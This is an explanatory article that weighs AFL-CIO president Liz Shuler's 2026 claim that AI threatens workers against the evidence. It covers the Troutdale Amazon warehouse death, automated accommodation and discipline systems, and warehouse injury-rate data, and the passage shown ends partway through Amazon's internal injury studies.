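# Liz Shuler's claim that AI is the biggest threat to working people: the April 2026 speech, the letter to Congress and the evidence

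## What Liz Shuler said on April 28, 2026

Liz Shuler is the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. On April 28, 2026, she told an audience at the National Press Club in Washington that unregulated artificial intelligence (AI) is "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". She warned about lost jobs and about software that tracks people at work, sets their pace and feeds into decisions on whom to hire or dismiss. By early May, 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute, had also asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute published their letter as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

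### The claim and its condition

Much of the claim's meaning depends on the word "unregulated", which comes from reporters' paraphrases. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* begins its quotation only at "the single biggest threat". Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) also paraphrases the condition, saying that AI threatens safety, privacy and job security "if left unregulated", and its headline omits it. An October analysis of the US midterm campaign in the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden, *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), also omits the condition when it quotes Shuler as calling AI the biggest threat.

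The two versions differ in how much regulation could help. Laws and contracts can reduce the threat if it comes from unregulated AI, and the argument is then about what employers may do, but rules can only limit the harm if AI itself is the threat. The rest of the speech fits the first version better. Shuler blamed companies when she spoke of workers "fired, hurt, even killed by companies that use AI without guardrails". "Guardrails" is her word for binding limits on how employers may use AI. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's state labor federation, had already used similar wording in October 2025, when she called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" in an AFL-CIO press release.

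Calling AI the biggest threat of a lifetime also ranks it above recessions, the offshoring of factories and the long decline of union membership. Neither same-day report has Shuler making that comparison or naming a yardstick for it. She did bring up offshoring five weeks later, in an interview with Diane Brady of *Fortune*. In *Can unions power the AI economy?*, Brady (2026) quotes her as saying that the country "did not have a plan" when production moved abroad, and left workers behind. This is an argument about repeating a mistake, and it does not establish that the new one will be larger.

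### What the AFL-CIO can do

Shuler rose through the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and has led the AFL-CIO since 2021, when her predecessor, Richard Trumka, died. She is the first woman in the post, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler to discuss AI and the future of work*. The federation had 65 member unions with nearly 15 million workers in April 2026. The same notice cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of U.S. union members in 2025, which was about 14.7 million, or 10 percent of wage and salary workers. The two totals cover different people because the AFL-CIO's includes retirees and leaves out some large unions, such as the Teamsters, that are outside the federation.

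The AFL-CIO's member unions, called affiliates, keep their own leaders, contracts and policies. Under the federation's constitution, as printed in its *Proposed Resolutions and Constitutional Amendments* (2017), national unions are "affiliated with, but are not subordinate to" the federation. The AFL-CIO lobbies Congress and state legislatures, campaigns in elections, researches contract language and coordinates unions that want to act together. It can expel an affiliate for corruption and settle disputes over which union organizes whom, but it cannot order the actors' union or the teachers' union to make AI a condition of its next contract. The affiliates call strikes and negotiate collective bargaining agreements, the binding contracts with employers on pay and working conditions.

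This matters because Shuler promised both kinds of action in the speech. She said that where Congress and regulators do nothing, the labor movement will use bargaining and strikes to win small victories, which are up to the affiliates to win. She had more authority to make her threat to politicians. "We don't care if you're Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump," she said, promising to hold candidates of both parties to account in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential race. *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says* (Ryan, 2026), a report from the same evening, led with that plan.

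Shuler wanted legislation because about nine in ten American employees do not belong to a union, and a contract clause that a union wins at one company does not protect workers at others. She advised the journalists in the room, however, to form a union, which she called "the single most effective tool" against AI's encroachment on their work.

### The claims and the evidence offered for them

On safety, Shuler described an Amazon worker who died on the job after, by her account, an algorithm got in the way of a reassignment. She also spoke of Las Vegas bartenders replaced by AI that could not tell when a guest had drunk too much, and of medical staff whom AI protocols kept from treating patients. She also cited national totals, which Broadband Breakfast reports as 7.5 million workers injured and 5,070 killed on the job in 2024.

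The count of deaths also appears in *Death on the Job*, the AFL-CIO's annual safety report. The federation had just released the 2026 edition ahead of Workers Memorial Day, according to *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*, from Georgetown University's Kalmanovitz Initiative. Shuler spoke on that day, April 28. The totals cover workplace injuries and deaths in general, not harm done by AI, and she used them as a baseline that AI could worsen.

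Her privacy claim was about electronic monitoring, the collection of data on workers by cameras, scanners, location trackers or software on their devices. "You can't surveil us in the bathroom," she said, and employers may not "steal our data without our consent". One example she gave was the tracking of "time off task", Amazon's measure of the minutes in which a warehouse worker records no work activity. She cited an AFL-CIO survey in which 94 percent of respondents said employers should tell workers about AI monitoring and 7 percent said theirs had done so.

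Shuler's point about discrimination had the least support. She said that employers "aren't going to discriminate against us or fire us by app", but neither same-day report includes a case or a figure on discrimination. The closest figure is the 95 percent of survey respondents who wanted a human, not a machine, to decide on hiring, firing and pay, which measures preference rather than discrimination. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO's statement of principles, had set out the underlying argument six months earlier. It warns of decision systems that exclude people by race, gender, age or disability and that are hard to detect or challenge.

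"Fire us by app" describes one form of what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to fully or partly automate how workers are assigned, scheduled, evaluated, disciplined or dismissed. The term covers both a program that ranks employees for a supervisor to review and one that sends the dismissal notice itself. Algorithmic management usually accompanies monitoring, since the software needs data to act on, but an employer can monitor workers without it, for example with a camera that isn't connected to a disciplinary system.

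Shuler turned last to displacement, the loss of jobs to technology. She cited a March forecast by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that AI could displace about 7 percent of US workers. Accounts of the time span differ. Broadband Breakfast reported it as within ten years, while People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, which has the longest quotations from the speech, quotes Shuler as saying "over the next few years". She then calculated that 7 percent of 163 million workers is 12 million people, "the size of Pennsylvania", though the correct figure is about 11.4 million.

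The speech's claims about safety, privacy and discrimination describe things that Shuler says employers already do ("It is a right now issue"), and they can be checked against workplace records. Her claim about jobs was based on a projection.

### "Anti-greed"

"This is not about workers being anti-technology," Shuler told the Press Club. "What we are is anti-greed." The first half was an old line, which appears in an undated AFL-CIO email to supporters as "not anti-technology. We're pro-worker." The newer ending adds an opponent, identified in the passage that People's World quotes at length as a "handful of billionaires" who get to "play God with our economy and our lives".

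Shuler wants AI to "augment" workers, meaning help them do a job instead of replacing them, and the 2025 principles use the same verb. The distinction can be hard to apply. If software lets one claims adjuster do the work of two, it augments the adjuster who stays and may displace the other. Whether it does depends on how much work comes in and what the employer does with the time saved, which is presumably why Shuler keeps returning to workers' say in how a company introduces a tool.

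What Shuler has said since the speech supports her claim that she does not oppose AI. In the June interview, Brady asked about the AFL-CIO's December 2023 partnership with Microsoft, which covers training and policies for responsible AI. Shuler praised it, wished that more chief executives "would take that leap of faith" and said she wanted companies to "get workers in the lab". The same month, she confirmed to Semafor that she would not support a moratorium on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. She wanted them built responsibly and with union jobs.

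### From 2023 to 2026

Shuler had been speaking about AI for years before the Press Club event. On August 29, 2023, while Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike partly over AI, she urged unions to lead the effort against job loss. *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (Kullgren, 2023) quotes her speech: "We feel afraid that technology is going to make us earn less." She demanded a share of the wealth that AI creates and "a voice at the table", and she was already promising to take guardrails to Congress. Her tone was friendlier at Harvard that December. Her prepared text, *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery* (Shuler, 2023), describes her own union's habit of working with companies on new technology as "common sense".

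The October 2025 principles set out these themes as eight priorities. When she launched them, Shuler rejected a "false choice" between American competitiveness and workers' rights. On a panel at Georgetown University, she said many of the executives she had met in Silicon Valley were ready to unleash AI "to make more money and to exacerbate inequality", according to *AFL-CIO's Shuler* in People's World.

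Shuler's language became harsher in 2026, though not consistently. On January 21, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, she said that if business leaders only want to "deskill, dehumanize, replace workers", then "absolutely you're gonna have a revolution". On the same panel, she proposed including workers in the process as a remedy, according to Common Dreams (2026). On March 26 the AFL-CIO held a Workers First AI Summit, where the speakers included corporate representatives. Shuler asked there, "Can we lead together", and called for "unconventional partnerships", according to the AFL-CIO's *This Is How We Build A Future That Works* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) contrasts the summit with a rival event in Washington two days earlier, funded by OpenAI, Google and other technology companies. Shuler was also already using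 the lines about bathrooms and firing by app, which Weykamp (2026) quotes in *Punching In*, in an account of the summit published three weeks before the Press Club speech.

On April 16 Shuler stood beside Senator Bernie Sanders and the presidents of the auto workers' and teachers' unions. She said that a race to advance AI at all costs with no protections for people "is reckless and dangerous". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) described the event as a sign that union leaders were escalating their opposition. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Sanders was there partly to press for a halt to data center construction. Shuler shared his alarm about AI, but her answer in June made clear that she did not share his call for a halt.

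Over these three years, Shuler mostly changed her target and the scale of the threat she described. In 2023 she described workers' fear of a technology. By April 2026 she was accusing billionaires and warning candidates by name, and calling AI the biggest threat to working people. Her audiences explain some of the variation, since she talked of partnership to an audience that included companies and of recklessness at a press conference with Sanders. Her requests hardly changed. In the 2023 speech she had already asked for a share of the gains, a voice in how employers introduce the technology and legal limits on its use.

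### What unions mean by "AI"

Shuler and her allies use "AI" for a wide range of software, much of it older than the large language models that write text and code, such as those behind ChatGPT. In 2023 she complained of an algorithm that set hotel workers' daily schedules and put the expensive rooms first. People's World counts Amazon's badges as AI. The badges send a radio signal when a worker leaves a post, and too much time off task leads to an automated dismissal, which a clock and a cutoff would be enough to trigger. NABET-CWA's *CWA President Claude Cummings Jr. Represents CWA at AFL-CIO AI Symposium* quotes Cummings, president of the Communications Workers of America, as saying at the March summit that "the same flawed AI" manages people at work and decides their credit scores. Lenders were already scoring borrowers by statistical formula decades ago. Written testimony to the House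 Education and Workforce Committee describes "AI management tools" that track and direct a worker's day, and its notes link to a Berkeley report on data and algorithms at work from 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

There is a fair case for using "AI" broadly. A worker who loses a job over a count of idle minutes is harmed just as much if the program was simple, and a law that covered only the newest models would miss most of what unions complain about. But the broad usage limits what any piece of evidence can prove. Injury records from warehouses that pace work by scanner can show whether algorithmic management hurts people, but they reveal very little about the effects of language models. Predictions of mass displacement depend on what the newer systems can do, and twenty years of scheduling software are a poor guide to that.

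## Individual cases: a warehouse death and overruled workers

Shuler told the story of a worker who died on the job, and the two same-day reports of her speech differ on the details. In the National Press Club's version, an algorithm blocked the reassignment of an Amazon worker with back pain, the worker died on site, and co-workers were told to work around the body. In Broadband Breakfast's version, which does not name Amazon, the worker reported feeling ill, and an AI system told the worker to keep working or risk being fired. Shuler said the worker died because no human being was there to supply "common sense".

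The two reports may describe different parts of the same story. A worker with a bad back could ask for a transfer, be refused and then get a warning for falling behind. But the refusal would be a decision about a medical accommodation and the warning would be a disciplinary notice. At a large company they could easily come from different programs, so anyone checking the story would need different records for each. Neither report gives the worker's name, the warehouse, the date or a medical link between the back pain and the death. Back pain does not usually kill, so there would have to be another condition that the heavy work made worse or that a break from it would have exposed.

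### The death at Troutdale

On April 6, 2026, 22 days before the speech, a 46-year-old man collapsed and died at PDX9, an Amazon warehouse in Troutdale, Oregon. The Western Edge, a small independent outlet, broke the story by interviewing employees and obtaining a 911 call through a public records request. Moneywise's *'Just don't look'* retells it in full. The man worked as a tote runner, stacking plastic bins on carts and hauling them to other workers. He fell on the second level, and the first emergency call came at about 1:55 p.m. The caller thought he was probably dead and described heavy bleeding from the head.

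A woman began chest compressions. A co-worker trained in CPR, whom the reports call Sam, asked to help because the woman would tire. According to HR Grapevine's *'Misinformation'*, the supervisor answered, "It has to be management or safety team." Jezebel's *Amazon Reportedly Told Employees to Keep Working as Warehouse Worker Lay Dying* places the best-known line from that afternoon, "just turn around and not look", in the same exchange, while Moneywise reports that a manager said it to workers more generally. Employees said they kept picking items and loading trucks for more than an hour. Some said people were still in the building at about 4 p.m., and that supervisors had not told everyone that a man had died.

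Amazon called the circulating accounts "misinformation", but its statement contradicts only some of them. The company said that the man collapsed "from what we now understand as a pre-existing medical issue". Three CPR-certified employees, two of them from the safety team, treated him and used a defibrillator until paramedics arrived. Amazon said it closed operations shortly afterwards and sent people home with pay. It also defended not evacuating other areas at once, saying this would have distracted staff from his care. That comes close to conceding the workers' main complaint. The two sides disagree about how long work continued, and one employee said a week later that pay for the full shift had still not arrived. Moneywise points out that Amazon did not address the claims that a manager turned Sam away and that others told people not to look.

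Most of the workers' side comes from The Western Edge's interviews with people who asked for anonymity to protect their jobs. Later articles largely repeat those interviews, so they add little independent confirmation. The 911 call is better evidence of the collapse and its aftermath, but it cannot show whether the man had asked for anything earlier, or what he had asked for.

Employees also suspected that conditions in the building had contributed to the death. They said Amazon had cut the number of tote runners, leaving the others with more to haul, and that new soundproof curtains had made the building hot. Amazon replied that the average temperature had fallen since it installed the curtains in February. One floor could still have been hot on a particular afternoon despite a lower two-month average, but the workers' impressions don't prove that it was. In KLCC's *Worker's Death at Oregon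 Amazon Warehouse Puts Spotlight on Fulfillment Center Safety* (2026), the TechCrunch reporter Amanda Silberling treated heat as one speculative explanation for a possible cardiac event. Moneywise did not report a cause of death because nobody had disclosed one.

### The meaning of "not work-related"

Amazon said that Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, had determined that the death was not work-related. Silberling said on KLCC that this meant the death had nothing to do with working conditions. According to Moneywise, however, the agency has said that the classification concerns reporting requirements and does not settle whether the workplace contributed to the death.

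The state's definition of a work-related case supports the broader reading. Under Oregon OSHA's *437-001-0700 Recording Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, an employer must treat a case as work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated an existing condition. The employer must also presume that a case resulting from events at work is work-related unless an exception applies. One exception covers symptoms that appear at work but result solely from something outside work. If a worker with an existing illness dies, the test is whether the worker would probably have lived without the event or exposure at work.

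Under that definition alone, "not work-related" would mean that the job played no part in the man's death. The agency says it decided less than that, and its explanation is the safer guide to its decision. Under a note in the rule, recording a death doesn't assign fault or prove a violation, so leaving one out presumably doesn't clear the employer. A report to the agency doesn't imply that work was to blame, because a separate Oregon OSHA rule requires employers to report every fatal heart attack at work. Amazon can fairly cite the classification against anyone who calls Troutdale a proven workplace killing, but not as evidence that heat, workload or a refused request made no difference.

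### Did software decide anything?

The published accounts of the Troutdale death don't mention back pain, a request for lighter duties or an app message threatening dismissal. The orders that shocked the co-workers came from human supervisors. This doesn't fit well with the lesson Shuler drew, because people with the power to stop work were nearby and, if the employees are right, chose to continue it. Silberling wondered whether the managers feared missing their targets. If they did, software may have contributed to the pressure on them, but that is a guess about their motives, and it would not mean that software made a decision about the man who died.

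It is also uncertain whether Shuler meant Troutdale. The connection is likely because the company matches, the death was recent, and the detail about working around a body is unusual. But nothing in the coverage matches the back pain or the algorithm she described. She may have had information from workers that reporters lacked, combined two cases, or been speaking of another death. The man's personnel file, including any requests he made and the name of the person or program that answered them, could settle the first possibility.

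Other Amazon cases resemble parts of her story. One worker died at the company's warehouse in Carteret, New Jersey, on July 13, 2022, during the Prime Day sale. According to Gothamist, Chris Smalls, then president of the Amazon Labor Union, wrote that the man had "warned management of chest pains" and that managers kept him working. Smalls did not say how he knew. Amazon attributed the death to a personal medical condition, according to WHYY's *OSHA investigates deaths of Amazon workers in New Jersey*. Federal OSHA later concluded that the company was not at fault. The case is close to the version of her story with the ill worker, except that Smalls blamed managers.

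Mark Takakura, a former Army medic, pulled carts loaded with hundreds of pounds of goods at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington. His back began to hurt after six months, and X-rays about a year into the job showed degeneration in the middle of his spine. He then struggled to keep up with the pace of work. A 2023 letter cites him as an example of lasting injury. The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health and labor, included the letter in the documents from its Amazon investigation. Amazon has rejected the investigation as a whole, and its published reply accused the committee of twisting information to fit a false narrative.

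### Accommodation by app

Whoever the worker in Shuler's story was, US law already regulates an employer's refusal of a transfer requested on medical grounds. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, meaning changes that let a person with a disability do the job. These can include a stool, a lifting limit or a move to a vacant position. The employer and worker should agree on the accommodation through discussion, which lawyers call the interactive process. Since 2023 a separate federal law has given pregnant workers similar rights.

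Large employers handle many of these requests through software, and Amazon's warehouse staff manage their shifts and time off in a phone app called A to Z. In a typical system, a request opens a case and starts a deadline for medical paperwork. A case manager, or a rule in the program, then compares the worker's restrictions with the duties available. Meanwhile, timekeeping software keeps counting absences. If approval comes late or doesn't reach that software, days the worker believed were covered can show up as unexcused. Enough unexcused absences lead to a warning, and a worker who doesn't answer it may lose the job.

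The worker can be dismissed even if no person or program refuses the request, because one program acted on schedule while a person or another program was slow. This makes responsibility hard to assign afterwards, and a rule against automated refusals would address only part of the problem.

Pregnant workers suing Amazon describe an outcome of this kind. Jacobin's *Pregnant Workers Say Amazon Is Violating Their Rights* (November 2026) reports on their class action. They say the company refused them chairs, extra bathroom breaks and relief from strenuous work. By their account, workers without a timely accommodation had to work as normal or take unpaid leave. The leave soon ran out, and Amazon then fired them for "job abandonment". No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if the workers prove all of them, strict attendance rules and overworked staff could explain the pattern. To show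 that software was responsible, the workers would need the case files and the logs of who or what issued each notice.

Disabled office staff at Amazon have accused the software more directly, complaining that automated systems were denying accommodations (HR Grapevine, 2025). In a staff survey covered in the same article, 71 percent said that more than half of their requests had gone unmet. Fortune (2025) reported what appears to be the same survey, which an employee repeatedly posted internally and Amazon repeatedly deleted. More than 200 people answered. One respondent, unable to drive after several strokes, had asked to work from home, and Amazon suggested moving closer to the office and taking mass transit. A person, rather than software, could have written that reply. People with a grievance were the most likely to respond to the survey, so the 71 percent figure does not represent disabled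 Amazon employees in general.

There is firmer evidence that Amazon's personnel system has sent baffling messages. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, 2021), a *New York Times* investigation, begins with Ann Castillo, whose husband had worked for the company for five years, most recently on Staten Island. In September 2020 she saw an email announcing his return to work on October 1, on the night shift, and could make no sense of it. The investigation describes a vast system for hiring, monitoring, disciplining and firing workers that was under strain before the pandemic and under more strain during it. Unlike Shuler's story, it names the family and gives the date and text of the message.

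Courts do not always accept a worker's complaint about the software. SHRM, the association of human resources managers, summarizes the case of an Amazon call center employee with Crohn's disease who said that his computer was logging his breaks wrongly. His supervisor had already replaced the computer and told him to ask human resources for an accommodation, but he did not. When she checked the logs, she found that he often switched his status near the end of a shift so that his calls went to colleagues. He admitted it, and after she consulted other managers, they dismissed him. He sued for failure to accommodate and wrongful termination, and lost. Software had recorded his conduct, but his supervisor investigated it and managers decided to dismiss him.

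Human staff can fail injured workers as well. In an opinion piece for Common Dreams, an Amazon worker whose shoulder gave out describes getting ice packs and heat treatments at the company's on-site first aid clinic for a month while still doing the job. The worker was campaigning with the advocacy group United for Respect (2023), which wanted Amazon to consult employees, make its decisions transparent and let people appeal a refusal. An appeal would help against a bad decision by a person or an automated system, if whoever heard it had the authority to reverse the decision and reached the case before the leave ran out.

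### Robot bartenders and nurses' scores

Part of Shuler's story about Las Vegas bartenders is easy to confirm. The Tipsy Robot, a bar on the Strip, had replaced its human bartender with two large robotic arms by 2018, according to Reason (2018). NPR's *Robots are pouring drinks in Vegas* (2023) reported that the bar opened a second location in 2023. By early 2024, some resorts were also using robot bartenders, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

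The other half, in which AI failed to notice that a guest had drunk too much, is harder to trace. The Press Club's report doesn't identify the bar, date or guest, so there is no employer's account to compare with it. The failure is plausible. A bartender can hear slurred speech, see someone sway and remember the last three rounds. A robotic arm that mixes whatever a customer orders has none of that information unless the owner adds a drink limit, a camera or an attendant. An attendant who watches the guests and can stop the machine would address much of Shuler's objection, though the bar might still employ fewer people.

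The Culinary Union, which represents the city's hospitality workers, had been watching robotics for years. Its leader, Ted Pappageorge, said in the Los Angeles Times report that "the combination of artificial intelligence and robotics" was what had changed by 2024. His members' main concern is their jobs. The union promised in a statement to The Washington Post that it would "not allow workers to be discarded", and its contracts with major resorts include terms on new technology.

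The Press Club's report names no hospital or protocol in Shuler's example of medical staff held back by AI protocols. The closest complaint on record comes from Sara Steffens, a former officer of the Communications Workers of America who now works for the nonprofit We Build Progress. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, she told a House subcommittee that hospitals were denying nurses adequate time and staffing on the basis of AI-generated "acuity scores". An acuity score rates how sick a patient is and how much care the patient will need. If it is too low, the hospital may put too few nurses on the shift, leaving each nurse less time per patient.

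This is a believable way for software to harm people without anyone intending it, but it is a weaker charge than Shuler's, because a nurse with too many patients can still treat the one in front of her, though later than she should. Steffens says the scores often underestimate how severe symptoms are, and she cites a survey by National Nurses United, a union with a stake in staffing levels. Her testimony does not compare any score with a patient's chart or include a response from any hospital. It would also need to show whether nurses could override the score, and whether a supervisor then sent more staff. If nurses could not override it, the software was overruling them in the sense Shuler meant, but if they could and there was nobody to send, the hospital was already short of staff.

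### From a case to a pattern

One personnel file could show that Shuler's story is possible if it contained a request for lighter work, an automatic refusal that no person reviewed, and a medical finding that the work contributed to the death. It would also show legislators where in the process to require human review. The cases above contain some of this evidence, but none contains all of it.

Even a complete file would not show how often this happens. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, and some of them will collapse at work from illness every year, whatever software the company runs. The cases that become public are also a poor sample. Local media apparently missed the Troutdale death for more than a week, until employees talked to The Western Edge, and a similar death with no willing witnesses might never be reported. The sample is also skewed the other way, because a request for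 a chair that the app approves in an afternoon rarely makes the news.

Cause is harder to establish, because a single case has nothing to compare it with. Blaming the software assumes that a human manager with the same information and targets would have let the worker stop. Some would have, but the co-workers at Troutdale describe supervisors who did the opposite. Finding out whether software makes work more dangerous requires comparing injury counts across many workplaces, some that use it heavily and some that do not.

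## Injury records: does work paced by software hurt more people?

Shuler's figure of 5,070 deaths for 2024 matches the official count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). That is 4 percent lower than in 2023, or 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. The Bureau classifies each death by what physically happened. Its *Fatal work injuries declined in 2024* lists 1,937 deaths from transportation incidents, 844 from falls, 756 from contact incidents, 733 from violence, 687 from harmful substances (410 of them drug and alcohol overdoses) and 93 from fires and explosions. None of these categories refers to AI or other software. If a driver died in a crash while hurrying to keep up with an app's schedule, the death would count as a transportation incident. Software may therefore have contributed to some of the 5,070 deaths, but the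 census can't show how many.

Shuler's figure of 7.5 million injuries is the top of an estimated range. The AFL-CIO's annual safety report estimates that private industry has between 5.0 million and 7.5 million injuries and illnesses a year, according to Georgetown University's Kalmanovitz Initiative. Employers report about 2.5 million cases a year to the Bureau. The federation's range is two to three times that number, to allow for cases that workers don't report or employers don't record. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* quotes the federation calling the official numbers "severe undercounts". The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* gives a figure between the employers' total and the federation's range, 3.95 million work injuries in 2024 for which someone sought medical advice.

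### From a scan to a warning

Warehouses are the best place to look for an effect of software on injuries, because scanners there time the work in seconds and federal law requires employers to report injuries site by site. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) gives the fullest description of software-paced work at Amazon. The committee's majority staff, who wrote it under Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from the company.

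A worker picks an item from a shelf that a robot has brought to the station, scans it and puts it in a bin. The software logs the time of the scan, and at some stations a timer on the screen resets. The software uses the scans to calculate the worker's rate, the number of items handled per hour, and managers compare it with a target. Workers at robotic sites told the committee about targets of up to 350 items an hour for stowing, 450 for picking and 600 for feeding small packages into a sealing machine. A worker feeding 600 an hour handles one package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

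Amazon's software also counts "unknown idle time" when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. More than an hour of idle time in one shift is classed as time off task. The rule was stricter in 2020, when the count began after five minutes without a scan.

A manager then asks the worker to account for the time. In December 2023 a worker at the warehouse in DuPont, Washington, attributed 48 idle minutes to several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, which left 34, and the worker received a written warning.

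Amazon has a separate procedure for people who work steadily but slowly. Each week it compares workers with others doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5 percent may face discipline. Repeated discipline ends in dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that this rarely happens. Software picks out the worker in both procedures, but in the DuPont case a person decided how much of the time to excuse.

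Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. It says its expectations reflect what the team at a site is achieving that week, and that most people meet them. Those targets may be realistic, but a ranking always has a slowest 5 percent, even if everyone speeds up. In 2020 Amazon limited the effect by warning workers in that group only if they also worked at less than half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether that limit still applies.

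### How a faster pace could injure people

The injuries at issue are mostly strains and sprains, which doctors call musculoskeletal disorders. They made up about 57 percent of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2024. Each reach or twist puts a small load on the same muscles and tendons, which recover if there is enough time before the next one. A higher target adds repetitions and leaves less time to recover. It also discourages careful lifting. One worker told the committee that bending, gripping and stepping as the training videos recommend takes far longer than the job allows.

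Fear of a warning could make this worse, since a worker who is behind may skip a stretch or a drink of water. Robots take over much of the walking and heavy lifting but leave the worker in one place repeating one movement. Reveal, an investigative news organization, found that Amazon expected about 100 items an hour from workers at traditional warehouses and as many as 400 at robotic ones, according to Carrier Management (2020). OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, warned Amazon in 2015 about ergonomic risks at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey.

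### What the injury rate measures

A recordable injury is one that leads to death, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. The recordable injury rate expresses these cases per 100 full-time workers:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the hours that 100 people work in a year of 50 forty-hour weeks. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) counts 39,062 cases at Amazon's US warehouses and delivery sites in 2024, when the company employed the equivalent of 649,293 full-time workers. At 2,000 hours each, they worked about 1.3 billion hours. Multiplying the cases by 200,000 and dividing by those hours gives 6.0 cases per 100 full-time workers.

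Because the rate is based on hours worked rather than headcount, having many part-timers doesn't make a company look safer. But a sprained wrist counts the same as a crushed hand, and the rate depends on what the employer records.

### Amazon compared with other warehouses

The Senate HELP Committee calculated injury rates for Amazon's warehouses from the company's own reports to OSHA. It compared them with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages for all US warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, which is the comparison Amazon prefers.

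| Year | Amazon warehouses | All large warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

The Strategic Organizing Center puts the 2024 rate at 6.2. Amazon reports a further fall of 16 percent in 2025, which implies a rate of a little over 5. The company measures its progress from 2019, the worst year in the table, and the committee objected because the 2019 rate was 24 percent higher than the 2017 rate. But the 2025 rate is also more than a quarter below the 2017 rate, so the rate has improved from either starting year.

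Although the injury rate fell, the number of cases across Amazon's warehouses and delivery sites rose slightly between 2021 and 2024, from 38,334 to 39,062, while the workforce grew by a third. Cases in which someone missed work fell from 11,839 to 7,624, and cases in which the injured person moved to light duty rose from 22,162 to 29,070. Some of that shift could come from milder injuries, and some from Amazon finding easier jobs for people it would once have sent home.

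According to the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions that campaigns against Amazon's safety record, Amazon employed 39 percent of US warehouse workers in 2024 and had 56 percent of the serious injuries, meaning those that led to missed work or light duty. Its serious injury rate was 5.9 per 100 workers, against 3.0 at other warehouses. People who cite this comparison usually leave out that the gap comes entirely from light-duty cases. Amazon had 4.9 of these per 100 workers, against about 1.5 at other warehouses, but its rate of injuries with missed work was lower than theirs, at about 1.0.

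Amazon's pace may explain that pattern by causing many more moderate strains, as the theory about repetition predicts. Or Amazon may record and reassign people with sore shoulders whom a smaller employer would tell to take it easy, without recording anything. Amazon has objected that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors file under other industry codes, according to *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024). The National Employment Law Project (2024), a critic of the company, also cautions that the site-level data may only approximate relative injury rates.

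Amazon and the committee also disagree about which warehouses Amazon should be compared with. Amazon says it belongs with large warehouses because its buildings average 1,400 employees. The committee replied that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses had more than 1,000. Both can be true, since a few very big sites raise the average. But Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of everyone who works in large US warehouses, so its preferred benchmark mostly compares Amazon with itself. The comparison with non-Amazon warehouses is more informative. Amazon has a stronger case in its delivery operations, where its 2023 injury rate was 6.3 and the industry's was 9.7.

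Injuries during Amazon's busiest weeks provide some evidence about the effect of pace. In the week of Prime Day in July 2024, Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries, up from 770 the week before. Some increase would occur even at a constant level of risk, because more people work longer hours in a busy week. But internal documents obtained by the committee show that injury rates also peak in these weeks. The documents also show understaffing, and Amazon filled only 71 percent of its hiring needs for Prime Day in 2021. Long hours and understaffing could therefore explain part of the peak without any change in the software.

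### Amazon's own studies

In the spring of 2020, because of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates, paused automatic warnings for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Injury rates fell to 40 percent below their 2019 level. Amazon set up an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. It examined 42 possible explanations using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

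The Senate HELP Committee obtained some of the results. Injury risk rose with the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first warning for speed. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 percent lower likelihood of a reported injury. The team concluded that pausing the warnings had helped reduce injuries and recommended keeping the pause. Amazon's leadership refused and asked for proposals that would not reduce productivity.

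This is the strongest evidence in the Senate report, because it comes from the company's own analysts and concerns the disciplinary system. It still has weaknesses. A worker with a sore back may slow down, get a warning and report the injury a week later, in which case the injury led to the warning. Time off also affects reporting, since someone with 40 hours of leave can go home with a sore shoulder and never file a claim. The team forecast that cutting leave to 26 hours would raise "injury reporting" by 25 percent. The drop in 2020 is not conclusive, because the pandemic changed too many other things at once.

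In 2022, after the Soteria team proposed slowing the robots, Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check its work. Core AI's economists and scientists concluded the opposite, that faster workers had fewer injuries. People who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were more "frail", meaning both slower and more prone to injury.

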